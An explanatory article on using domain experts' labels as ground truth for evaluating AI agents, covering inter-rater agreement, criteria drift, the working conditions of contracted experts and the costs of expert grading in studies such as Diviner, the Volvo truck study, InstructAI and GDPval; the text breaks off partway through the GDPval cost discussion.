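# Using domain experts' judgments as ground truth for AI agents, and the cost of expert labelling

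## What an expert label is and why AI agents need one

An expert label is a domain expert's recorded judgment on one case that an AI system has handled. A domain expert is someone who does or has done that kind of work professionally, rather than the engineer who builds the system. Developers collect expert labels to test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as database queries. The labels serve as ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct when developers score the agent. When an agent drafts contracts, answers customers or investigates a breakdown, a domain expert is often the only person who can tell whether it did the work well.

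At Meta, an agent called Diviner investigates failures in the systems that rank and recommend content. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring incident in which servers that run AI models start to reject requests and their processes keep dying. The cause can be a failing upstream service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in a form the servers cannot handle, and each calls for different evidence and a different repair. The agent might blame a configuration change made twenty minutes earlier, but the timing alone proves little. If responders reverse the change and the service stays down, the change was not the only cause, and may not have been a cause at all. A log search that finds no errors counts against a suspected cause only if it covered the right machines and the right minutes and ran to the end.

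The engineer who built the agent can follow all these steps and still be unable to mark the answer right or wrong. The engineer knows how the agent picks its next query, but marking the answer requires knowing how the serving system behaves when it is healthy, which the people who run that system know. Often no single person knows enough. At Meta, the first responder works out which services, regions and time windows the failure affects, a serving expert compares the symptom with recent changes, and experts on traffic, experiments or configuration join when the evidence points to their systems. For some incidents, nobody ever finds a definite cause.

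Ghosh and colleagues report that Diviner names the exact cause in 45% of scored cases and gives a useful direction in 60%. Both figures exclude incidents whose records contained too little information to support a verdict. An answer counts as exact if it matches the cause in records that the responders had reviewed, and neither percentage could be calculated without those records. A model judge (a language model that grades another model's work) made the comparison, and two domain experts independently scored a sample to check it.

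ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines a label as the target variable assigned to a sample, and ground truth as the value of that variable for a particular item. A note adds that the term "ground truth" does not imply that the value matches the real world. Practitioners tend to write more confidently. Microsoft's *Ground Truth Curation Process for AI Systems* (2025) refers to "accurate, verified answers", though its process has experts check every answer, because a database query can run without error and still return the wrong records if its author misread the question. The standard's more cautious definition is the better one to keep in mind, because an agent can lose points for a correct answer when the label is wrong.

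### Where a correct answer can come from

Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to check first whether an agent's work can be judged without them. Sometimes it can be judged by its observed outcomes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed agents. One team's agents help clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and the feedback arrives late, as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Such outcomes have the advantage of being real, but they tend to have several possible causes. An insurer may refuse a claim because of the agent's mistake or its own policy, and when a service recovers after a restart, it is still unclear which of five possible faults the restart cleared.

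An automatic check is faster. A compiler shows whether code builds, and a test suite shows within minutes whether a repair works, which is why Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case. Checks also work outside programming when the task leaves a definite state behind. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's last message may announce a booking, but the check looks for the reservation in the database. Such checks are cheap and repeatable, but brittle. In one test that Anthropic examined, the grading code rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991.

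Researchers can also create incidents with a known cause by deliberately breaking a system. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) uses a tool to inject faults into a demonstration application, so the true cause of every incident is on record, but it limits its findings to that application and that tool. Even when the cause is known, a correct answer can be lucky. Lyu (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, replayed captured faults to eleven language models and found that a model could name the right cause without having gathered the evidence that would confirm it. Automatic scoring gives these diagnoses full marks. For GPT-5, they made up 33.1% of cases on one test application and 29.4% on another.

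Comparing the text of an agent's explanation with a reference text is not a reliable way to score it, though developers working with real incidents are tempted to use such proxies. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of agents that looks for software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, using 12 past incidents whose repair was known. In one incident, a truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that stood for a forbidden drop. The person who filed the ticket blamed missing hysteresis (a margin that keeps a switch from flipping back and forth near its threshold) in the speed-limit control. The hysteresis was actually missing from the switch that turns off the search for undrivable ground above a certain speed. The two explanations share most of their words but point an engineer to different code.

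Seegers and colleagues used a better proxy, checking whether the agents pointed to the code that the real repair changed. Its results still differed from the experts' judgments in 4 of the 12 incidents. In three of these, the agents named a file or module that the repair had changed, but both experts rejected every explanation. In the fourth, both experts accepted an explanation that matched none of the changed code.

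An expert's judgment is the only source of ground truth left when no program can recognise a right answer, the consequences of an answer come too late or could have several causes, and nobody planted the answer beforehand. Many agents work under those conditions. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs. Those people included operators and ordinary users as well as domain experts, so the figure overstates the use of expert labels in the strict sense.

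### The forms a label takes

Pass or fail is the simplest form of expert label, but it places the strictest requirements on the task. Anthropic's rule is that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. A pass also doesn't show how close the work was to the threshold, and the pass rate depends on where someone sets that threshold. In the Volvo study, experts rated each explanation from 1 to 5, and a 4 was enough to count as correct because the repair would be made in the right place. Both experts accepted an explanation in 4 of 12 incidents. If the threshold were 3, which means the explanation names the faulty subsystem but misses the defect, that number would be 8.

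To give a preference, an expert compares two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one, without having to set a pass mark. People find this easier when quality is a matter of degree, as with a report or a design, but a preference doesn't show whether the better piece was good enough to use.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that the expert uses to score the work. Its advantage is that the expert can give partial credit. In Anthropic's example, a customer-service agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is still better than one that fails immediately. A rubric can also stop agents from earning points too easily. Diviner's rubric, for example, gives no credit for an exact cause when the agent merely restates the symptom.

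An expert can write or approve a reference answer before the agent attempts the task, and graders then compare each attempt with it. Each entry in Microsoft's process holds the user's question, the item it concerns and the records that a correct query returns. Some entries have no records because a correct query would return none. Labels for outages also need to preserve the evidence, which expires. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes labels at the monitoring company Datadog that pair the root cause with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) A reference answer has a large practical advantage over a verdict on a single run because it can grade every future version of the agent. Its weakness is that graders may mark a different correct answer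 wrong.

A corrected transcript is the form of expert label that takes the most work to produce. The transcript is the full record of a run, including every tool call and result. The expert marks where the agent went wrong and writes what should have happened instead. For example, an expert might strike out a step where the agent treated a timed-out search as proof that there were no errors. Correcting the transcript can expose bad reasoning behind a right answer, which judging only the final answer cannot.

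### How far two experts agree

Whatever the form, a label is one person's opinion until somebody checks it against another's. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent raters give the same verdict on the same case. Suppose two experts each judge the same 100 runs of an agent:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Expert A fails** | 10 | 10 |

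They give the same verdict on 70 + 10 = 80 of the 100 runs, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But each expert passes 80 of the runs, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two people who each passed 80% of runs independently at random would both pass a given run with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, giving an expected agreement of 0.68.

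Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the experts have covered:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These two experts have covered three eighths of the distance.

Raw agreement overstates how well experts agree when most cases pass, because the easy passes make up most of the count. Developers want to find the failures, and the experts agreed on only 10 of the 30 runs that at least one of them failed. With raw agreement still at 0.80, kappa changes with the mix of passes and failures. If the experts both pass 40 runs, both fail 40 and split the other 20 evenly, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. If they both pass 80 and split the other 20 evenly, so that they never agree on a failure, chance agreement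 is 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

For the same reason, kappa can be low even when the experts mostly agree. When nearly everything passes, a few split verdicts lower it sharply. Seegers and colleagues used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which suits ratings on a scale, and reported plain agreement beside it because of this problem. Publishing the four counts in the table is better still, since readers can compute the rest from them.

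One expert accepted at least one of the agents' explanations in 9 of the 12 incidents, and the other did so in 4. Both accepted in 4, only one did in 5, and neither did in 3. Raw agreement is 7/12, or 0.58, chance agreement is 0.42, and kappa is 0.29. The two engineers were on the same team, used the same written scale and could see the known repair. The stricter one accepted an explanation only in incidents where the other did too, so agreement was as high as totals of 9 and 4 allow. The whole gap at the level of incidents therefore comes from how strict each of them was. Teams can often close a gap like that by adjudication, which means settling a disagreement through discussion or through a further, usually more senior, expert. Disagreements on principle, which psychiatrists sometimes have, are harder to settle.

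The gap between the experts also makes their labels a less reliable standard for anything measured against them. One of the study's two model judges agreed with the lenient expert on all 12 incidents but with the strict one on only 7, so its score depends on which expert labelled the incidents. The same model had produced the explanations, which may have biased its judgments in their favour. Kappa can be high even when both experts are wrong, for example because they were taught the same wrong rule of thumb.

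### What a set of labels costs

The bill for a set of labels is a product:

cost = cases × raters per case × hours per judgment × hourly rate × number of times the set must be redone

The last factor, the number of labelling passes, is 1 if experts label the set only once. If two experts each label 200 cases, at half an hour per judgment and an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the first pass costs $20,000. A second pass would bring the total to $40,000. Real rates vary widely by profession.

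Expert labelling takes more work than the number of cases suggests. For each of 12 incidents, every Volvo expert rated three explanations and gave two more ratings to the timeline of events, which makes 60 ratings per person. Running the agents cost a median of $8.69 per incident, which Seegers and colleagues call small compared with the cost of an engineer's time. Two teams, one working on insurance approvals and one on software incidents, told Pan and colleagues that they had spent months collecting and labelling data.

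The cost of redoing labels is the easiest to leave out of a budget. Verdicts on an agent's output go stale as soon as the agent changes, while reference answers last until the service changes or somebody finds a flaw in the set. Barton writes that Datadog had to discard and regenerate many of its early labels because the snapshots had captured too little of the surrounding noise, and that the number of labels fell by 35%.

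Each way of saving money lowers a particular factor in the cost. Careful sampling and statistical correction reduce the number of cases. Giving only part of the set to a second expert reduces the number of raters per case. Experts spend fewer hours per judgment when they correct a draft instead of starting from nothing, or when they judge as part of work they already do. A model judge replaces the expert's hourly rate with the price of computing for the cases it takes over. Settling the criteria before labelling starts, and keeping more evidence than the first version needs, reduce the number of times the set must be redone.

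Replacing experts with models and using fewer experts both carry risks. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested models as substitutes for experts on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine, with the experts' consensus as ground truth. The best of the four models without extended reasoning matched the consensus on about 69% of items. Those models are now well out of date, but testing whether a newer one does better still requires expert labels to compare it with. The risk of using fewer experts is harder to notice. Seegers and colleagues point out that with only one of its two engineers, the Volvo study would have reported either 9 solved incidents or 4, depending on the engineer, and readers would not have known that the other engineer's count was different.

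## Agreeing on what counts as good: educators and a university chatbot

The two Volvo engineers differed in strictness, but they had a written scale and could look up the repair that fixed each truck. There is no such record for checking advice to a lecturer whose students have stopped speaking in class, so developers of a system that gives this kind of advice first have to learn from experts what good advice is. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed one team trying to do this.

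The team worked on InstructAI, a chatbot meant to answer instructors' questions about teaching at a private university in the United States. The team's developers were a user-experience project manager, a technical lead and a software engineer. The domain experts were consultants from the university's teaching and learning centre, who advise faculty. A scholar of pedagogy at the centre set the project's goals.

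Szymanski joined the team for 12 weeks between June and August 2025 and observed it for 70.8 hours, in daily meetings, planning sessions and workshops with the experts. She also had access to the team's messages and email. Towards the end, the researchers interviewed all three developers, the scholar and experts who had taken part, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Observing a team makes it possible to record the reasons for a decision while people are still arguing about it. But the study covers one team at one university, and the researchers did not calculate agreement between independent readers of the notes.

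### Conversations to learn from

The developers wanted examples of expert consultations, both to train the chatbot and to test it against. They dropped the idea of recording the real consultations that the centre held every day, because obtaining consent would have taken extra work and recording might have made faculty less willing to come or to speak freely. Instead, they staged consultations, with team members and people who had taught playing the clients. They recruited only four participants, and the transcripts were full of fillers and half-sentences and needed a lot of editing. People also talk to a consultant differently from how they type to a chatbot.

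For the third attempt, the team built a simulator in which a language model played an instructor with a problem and the expert typed the consultant's replies. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, used it at their own pace and produced more than 130 dialogues, about seven each. A model judge rated the simulated instructors from good to excellent on criteria that included the breadth of their concerns, but one expert found that the problems started to repeat after two or three conversations. Consultants also consider it central to their work that faculty, who sometimes arrive in a vulnerable state, know that what they reveal will not damage their careers. The simulator left this out, because a simulated instructor does not need that assurance.

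The team judged 130 dialogues too few for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. It generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues that imitated the structure and tone of the experts' dialogues, instead of asking experts for more. Nobody had time to check the synthetic dialogues directly, so the developers looked only at what the chatbot wrote after training on them.

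Imitating the experts' dialogues produces more examples but adds no expert input. If an expert gave poor advice in one dialogue, several copies may repeat it, and situations that the simulator never produced will probably still be missing. A chatbot trained on the imitations will probably do better on the original dialogues than on new questions, so the originals are a weak test of whether it can advise anyone else.

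### Criteria that experts and developers wrote together

The developers drafted their first criteria from online guides to good practice and found the result generic. The project manager's impression was that the draft rated about six out of ten and that experts could raise it to nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, for a total of nine hours of expert time.

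The experts first heard how a model judge would apply the criteria, then edited the draft in a shared document. Next they looked at chatbot answers beside the judge's scores, and where they disagreed with a score they reworded the criterion, adjusted the scale or added context. Finally they tried the chatbot themselves. They couldn't rerun the judge during the session to see whether new wording changed its scores, so their edits stayed small. One expert suggested adding this ability. The workshops therefore produced criteria that the experts found acceptable, but no evidence that the judge would apply them as an expert would.

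Part of the difficulty was putting tacit knowledge into words. A consultant can recognise good advice without being able to list what makes it good. One expert said it took time to connect the criteria to experience at work and asked to see them beforehand. Another kept thinking about what the chatbot should do, when the task was to judge whether the criteria described it. These difficulties are unsurprising, since the experts had never designed a grading scheme for a machine, but they mean that a short session with an expert doesn't necessarily produce the standard that person applies at work.

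The team had planned to have experts rate the chatbot's answers and to compare their ratings with the judge's. For each rating, the expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. This quickly proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would score. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, then used it to compare InstructAI with another GPT model. The technical lead noticed that additions to the instructions could change the scores.

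By this stage, many of the labels came from developers, one of whom had said that they were not experts in the field. Their labels may have been good enough to catch obvious mistakes. Checking whether they were reliable for anything subtler would have required an expert to rate a sample of the same answers without seeing the developers' scores, much as two experts checked the model judge for Meta's Diviner.

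The developers also treated a criterion as unimportant if nearly every answer earned full marks on it. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it is riskier for deciding whether a chatbot is fit for use, because a later version could fail a criterion that both models satisfy today.

### Tired experts and borrowed knowledge

The expert who noticed the repetition worked on the simulator for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and picked the more unusual problems to stay engaged. Typing added to the strain, and the expert thought speaking would be easier to keep up. If many experts choose cases this way, the data will contain too little of the ordinary work that makes up most of a consultant's week.

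In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Microsoft researchers Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) designed a lighter task. Each finance professional saw three model-written business briefs side by side, picked the best for content, for formatting and overall, then wrote what was good about it and what would improve it. The task was meant to take less than five minutes per query. The 411 participants wrote 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 queries, about nine per person, and a language model used the critiques to revise the briefs.

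In a blind comparison, 100 other professionals judged the revised briefs better than the originals that the first group had ranked highest. Revisions based only on the votes did about as well overall as those based on the written comments, although the comments led to changes with more financial substance. This suggests that a team can sometimes get much of the value of an expert's judgment from votes alone. However, the participants were what Ling and colleagues call semi-experts, with relevant but not perfectly matched experience. The method also needs a model that can already write a draft worth correcting, and it is less clear how it would capture the way a consultant draws out a client's real problem.

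The educators took part because they were curious about AI, were paid by the university, and wanted to understand a tool they might recommend to faculty. One, a self-described sceptic, valued being involved. They trusted the university and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company, though one expert still remarked of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks".

Those replies went into the synthetic dialogues and then into the trained model, after which it is hard to trace advice back to a person. The project had approval to use the data this way, but Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether contributions will be used for training, testing or deployment. They also recommend that teams consider limiting reuse and offering recognition beyond an hourly wage, such as authorship. Separating the uses seems right, because someone may be glad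 to help find a chatbot's mistakes but not want to train it to do their job.

### Criteria drift

The educators revised their criteria as they compared them with real answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) had already described this in *Who Validates the Validators?* and named it criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading.

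In one study, nine practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds automatic checks, then keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The standard task was to check a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another had to work out whether a rule against hashtags still allowed the model to list Nike when the tweet said "#Nike".

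An invented example shows what this does to a score. Suppose a model lists three items for each of 100 tweets. In 60 answers all three are proper nouns, in 25 only two are, and in 15 fewer than two are. Under the strict rule the model passes 60% of the time, and under the looser one 85%. If a grader changes rules after the first 40 answers, taken in random order, and never goes back, the expected pass rate is:

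(40 × 0.60 + 60 × 0.85) / 100 = (24 + 51) / 100 = 0.75

That figure doesn't correspond to either rule. If the grader applies the strict rule this month and the looser one next month, the score will go up by 25 points even if the model hasn't changed.

Drift is often simple learning. Graders may find that a rule written in advance is stricter than any user needs. But Shankar and colleagues report that participants reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, which could also mean that they were getting used to its mistakes. The grades alone don't show which happened. One participant gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

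Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, since a new model or a changed instruction produces new outputs to react to. They compare this to courts, which keep refining a standard as cases arrive. Their evidence is too limited to establish this. The participants were developers who had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and many wanted more time to iterate.

In a later test with domain experts, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria after reading only a request, then revised them after seeing three models' answers. The test confirmed that criteria drifted, with experts adding criteria in response to errors in the answers. But the experts could also specify a great deal before seeing any output. One dietitian required recommended breakfast cereals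 to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre. A first draft is therefore worth writing, even though it will be incomplete. The later criteria also tended to follow features of the particular answers the experts saw, which is a reason to show them a varied batch.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers became familiar with their criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They confused one criterion with another and tended to treat many references as a sign of credibility, whether or not the references were genuine or relevant.

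Experts can also change their scores even when their criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that they would see it again. The average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Individual scores varied much more. The repeat ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that they matched exactly, and one person's score would have to shift by about 4.4 points to be confidently read as a real change of mind. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. The evidence therefore points more to noise in individual ratings than to the steady drift that the title suggests.

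Noise and small shifts in the ratings still matter when a team measures progress. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose AI-generated ideas for the second. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the score of an idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by 0.44, and the gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted that rise. Without the repeated idea, they would have had no reason to doubt the improvement. The estimate was rough, so a modest real gain remains possible.

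All this is a reason not to write the specification first and treat it as final. Settling criteria before labelling starts can save money, because each later change means regrading old cases or throwing them out, but experts can settle the criteria only by grading a trial batch. The criteria must also stay fixed while a team compares two versions of an agent, so the sensible time to freeze them is after the trial batch and before the comparison. Regrading the same few cases in every round costs little and shows whether the graders' standards have changed.

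### Real questions and in-house judges

Microsoft avoided some of these difficulties by asking experts for something more concrete. Its engineers, working for a customer, invited domain experts to a workshop and collected the questions the experts ask in their own work. The experts received prompts in advance, such as what information is hard to find or requires searching several systems. They put dozens of questions on a shared virtual whiteboard, and the group then marked each with the data sources needed to answer it.

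Engineers and the customer's data scientists wrote a database query for each question and ran it on several items, including ordinary items, items that should return nothing, and items that return unusually large or messy results. The experts reviewed the answers in a spreadsheet that had a row for each question and item pair and a column for comments. When a comment showed that the engineers had misunderstood a question, they corrected the query and a program regenerated the spreadsheet for another review.

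Experts find it easier to say whether a query returned the right maintenance records than to define good teaching advice, but they can still change their minds. Someone who asks for the "most recent" updates may see the results and realize that the query should have covered a longer period. Microsoft's cycle allows for this because a correction takes one edit and a rerun. The experts were also prospective users, so they had a reason to care about the result. Microsoft doesn't report how many hours they spent or how often they agreed, so it is hard to compare the cost of this process with that of others.

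Both projects drew on people close to the work, which practitioners also recommend in hamel.dev's *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*. They call outsourcing the analysis of an AI system's failures "usually a big mistake", because outside labellers lack unspoken knowledge that no rubric fully captures, and because the people who fix the system no longer see how it fails. For most teams, they recommend giving one internal expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final say. If that person has little time, a developer can ask them to think aloud while reviewing a handful of cases for an hour. The InstructAI workshops might have gone better with some think-aloud review, since it lets experts judge cases before anyone asks them for rules.

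The advice has exceptions. Outsiders can take on mechanical checks or translation, and a company without its own expert can hire one, as the study-tool company AnkiHub did with fourth-year medical students. The advice is weakest in its reliance on a single judge, whose labels may be consistent but hide the kind of disagreement the Volvo study found. The practitioners write from experience and don't compare in-house labels with outsourced ones.

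### Paid to teach a machine one's own job

Many AI developers hire outside experts on a large scale. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, bankers and journalists who do such work for high hourly pay but are easy to discard.

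*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya. She had moved into content marketing for stability but lost that work to ChatGPT. After an AI interviewed her, Mercor hired her to write questions that people might ask a chatbot, ideal answers to them and detailed criteria for a good answer. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

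She still liked the work, which was interesting and well paid, and she said it felt like having a real job. Two days after she started, the project suddenly paused, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent she needed to get a flat. When Mercor offered another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the feature, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

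These conditions could affect labels. A contractor who expects the work to vanish has a reason to work as many hours as possible, even when tired, and may hesitate to tell a supervisor that a criterion makes no sense. Someone who doesn't know what a model is for can't easily say which mistakes would matter to its users. An expert who expects the system to compete for their job might hold back their best tricks. But good pay and interesting work are also reasons to take care, and the InstructAI expert who joked about giving away tips and tricks kept giving them.

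Szymanski and colleagues recorded what the educators said about fatigue and ownership, but did not measure whether either affected how hard they worked or how candid they were. Zhang and colleagues came slightly closer to measuring effort. They found no significant link between a rating and how late in the session the researcher gave it, though each session had only seven ideas and took 20 to 30 minutes. A developer could run a stronger test by repeating cases early and late in a long shift and comparing the labels. Candour would be harder to test, because when an expert leaves out a piece of advice, the remaining answer may contain no mistake.

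## Industry professionals comparing finished work in GDPval, and what their hours cost

OpenAI also hired outside professionals for GDPval, a test that avoids much of the trouble the educators had with criteria. An expert compares finished pieces of work side by side and picks the better one, so nobody has to define good work in advance. But each comparison takes the expert more than an hour.

### Tasks taken from real jobs

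*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including software developers, social workers and audio technicians. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they are the occupations with the largest total wages among those where computer work makes up at least 60% of tasks.

The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet, drawing or recording the professional produced in response.

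Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a task for the sound technician of a touring band. The band's management needs a one-page stage plot to send to each venue before the band arrives. The drummer sings but doesn't wear in-ear monitors, and so needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. A program could check that the page is a landscape PDF, but it takes someone who has set up stages to judge whether a crew could work from it.

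Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's rules. Someone from the occupation then checked that the work was typical and that a colleague could complete it with the files supplied, and a third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Models also screened submissions for missing files or work that looked too easy, but the experts were free to ignore the results. This checking could make the tasks clear and realistic, but it couldn't ensure that two professionals would prefer the same reply.

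### Picking the better deliverable

For grading, OpenAI used a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Graders from each task's occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, including the professional's own. They ranked the deliverables and explained their choices in writing.

Hiding the source is meant to keep graders' opinions of AI from affecting their judgment, but it worked only partly. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Its own models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who recognised a machine's work could have marked it up or down for that reason.

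Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the first round, in 2025. Graders preferred its work to the professional's, or called a tie, in 47.6% of comparisons. Those models are long out of date, but the round still shows that graders' preferences reflect appearance as well as accuracy. Claude's deliverables stood out for their layout and GPT-5's for their accuracy. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work before submitting, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. It is reasonable for appearance to count, because a real client would also notice faults such as black squares in a PDF. But anyone who wants to know whether the figures are right has to read the graders' reasons as well as their rankings.

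Losing a comparison also doesn't mean the work was unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate how bad a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables was. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5 had done better than the professional.

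### How often two experts agreed

A grader's verdict becomes a score of 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable:

agreement = average of (1 − |first score − second score|)

Two graders get an agreement score of 1 if both prefer the model, 0.5 if one prefers the model and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer opposite sides. On this measure, Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement between experts.

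Graders who chose at random would already score above 50%. Suppose they never call a tie and pick each side half the time. They would match in half of the comparisons and be a full point apart in the rest, so agreement would be 0.50. If they instead used all three scores equally often, there would be nine equally likely pairs of scores. Three pairs match, four are half a point apart and two are a full point apart, so:

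agreement = 1 − (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 9 = 0.56

The experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Correcting for chance gives a Cohen's kappa between 0.34 and 0.42, and even that may be too high when one side nearly always wins, because graders then agree more often by chance. GPT-4o beat the professional in about one comparison in eight. Two graders who picked it that often at random, with no ties, would agree 0.875² + 0.125² = 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the weakest models and explain that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the higher agreement could also be due to chance.

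GDPval calls kappa and Krippendorff's alpha less suitable because its scores are ordered. This isn't a strong reason, since both measures can handle ordered scores. The Volvo study used alpha for ordered ratings, and a weighted form of kappa gives half credit for a half-point gap, as GDPval's formula does.

With agreement this low, one expert's verdict on one task is weak evidence. A model's overall win rate is more reliable, because it averages many verdicts and random disagreements tend to cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove tastes the graders share, such as a liking for polished slides.

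### The automated grader

Because experts are slow and expensive, OpenAI also built a judge based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than they agreed with each other. The gap looks larger after correcting for chance agreement, with the judge scoring between 0.23 and 0.31, or two thirds to three quarters of a second expert's score.

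The judge agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This is a problem because a company mostly wants a cheap grader for testing its own next model.

The judge also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Some required internet access, and three software tasks needed programming languages other than Python. The judge also had trouble with some fonts and with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues left these 12 tasks out when they calculated the 65.7%, and they still recommend using human experts for grading.

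### The bill for testing one model

Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The professionals estimated that a task takes 9.49 hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues used median US wages to value that time at $398.46, or about $42 an hour. They also timed the graders, who took 109 minutes on average, worth $86.

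| Assumption | Cost per comparison | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| One hour at $42 | $42 | about $83,000 |
| The measured 109 minutes, at median wages | $86 | about $170,000 |
| One hour at $400, a top advertised rate for lawyers | $400 | $792,000 |

These totals are rough calculations from published figures, not spending reported by OpenAI. The 109 minutes may be too high for an average comparison, because it covers only the first time a grader saw each task, and ranking several deliverables in one sitting would spread the reading time over several comparisons. But median wages are too low for people chosen for their seniority, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

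OpenAI pays for the professional's deliverable once, but it needs new expert comparisons for each new model. Testing all seven models in the first round took up to 13,860 comparisons, which would cost about $582,000 at the lowest rate in the table.

A cheaper design would use one attempt and one grader per task. The 220 comparisons would cost about $9,000 at the lowest rate, with a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points for a model that wins half the time. Nine times as many comparisons would cut that to about 2 points if they were all independent, but each task would account for nine of them, so the gain in precision would be smaller. Choosing cases carefully can also save money. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) needed about a third fewer expert labels to check a model judge when they selected which cases to label.

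### Checking costs more than producing

The same figures show how expensive expert review is when people use a model at work. GPT-5 produced a deliverable in about four and a half minutes for less than a dollar, while a professional took 404 minutes and cost $361 on average, according to this part of the paper. On those numbers alone, the model was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper.

But somebody has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews its work, and does the task alone if the work isn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is:

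4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

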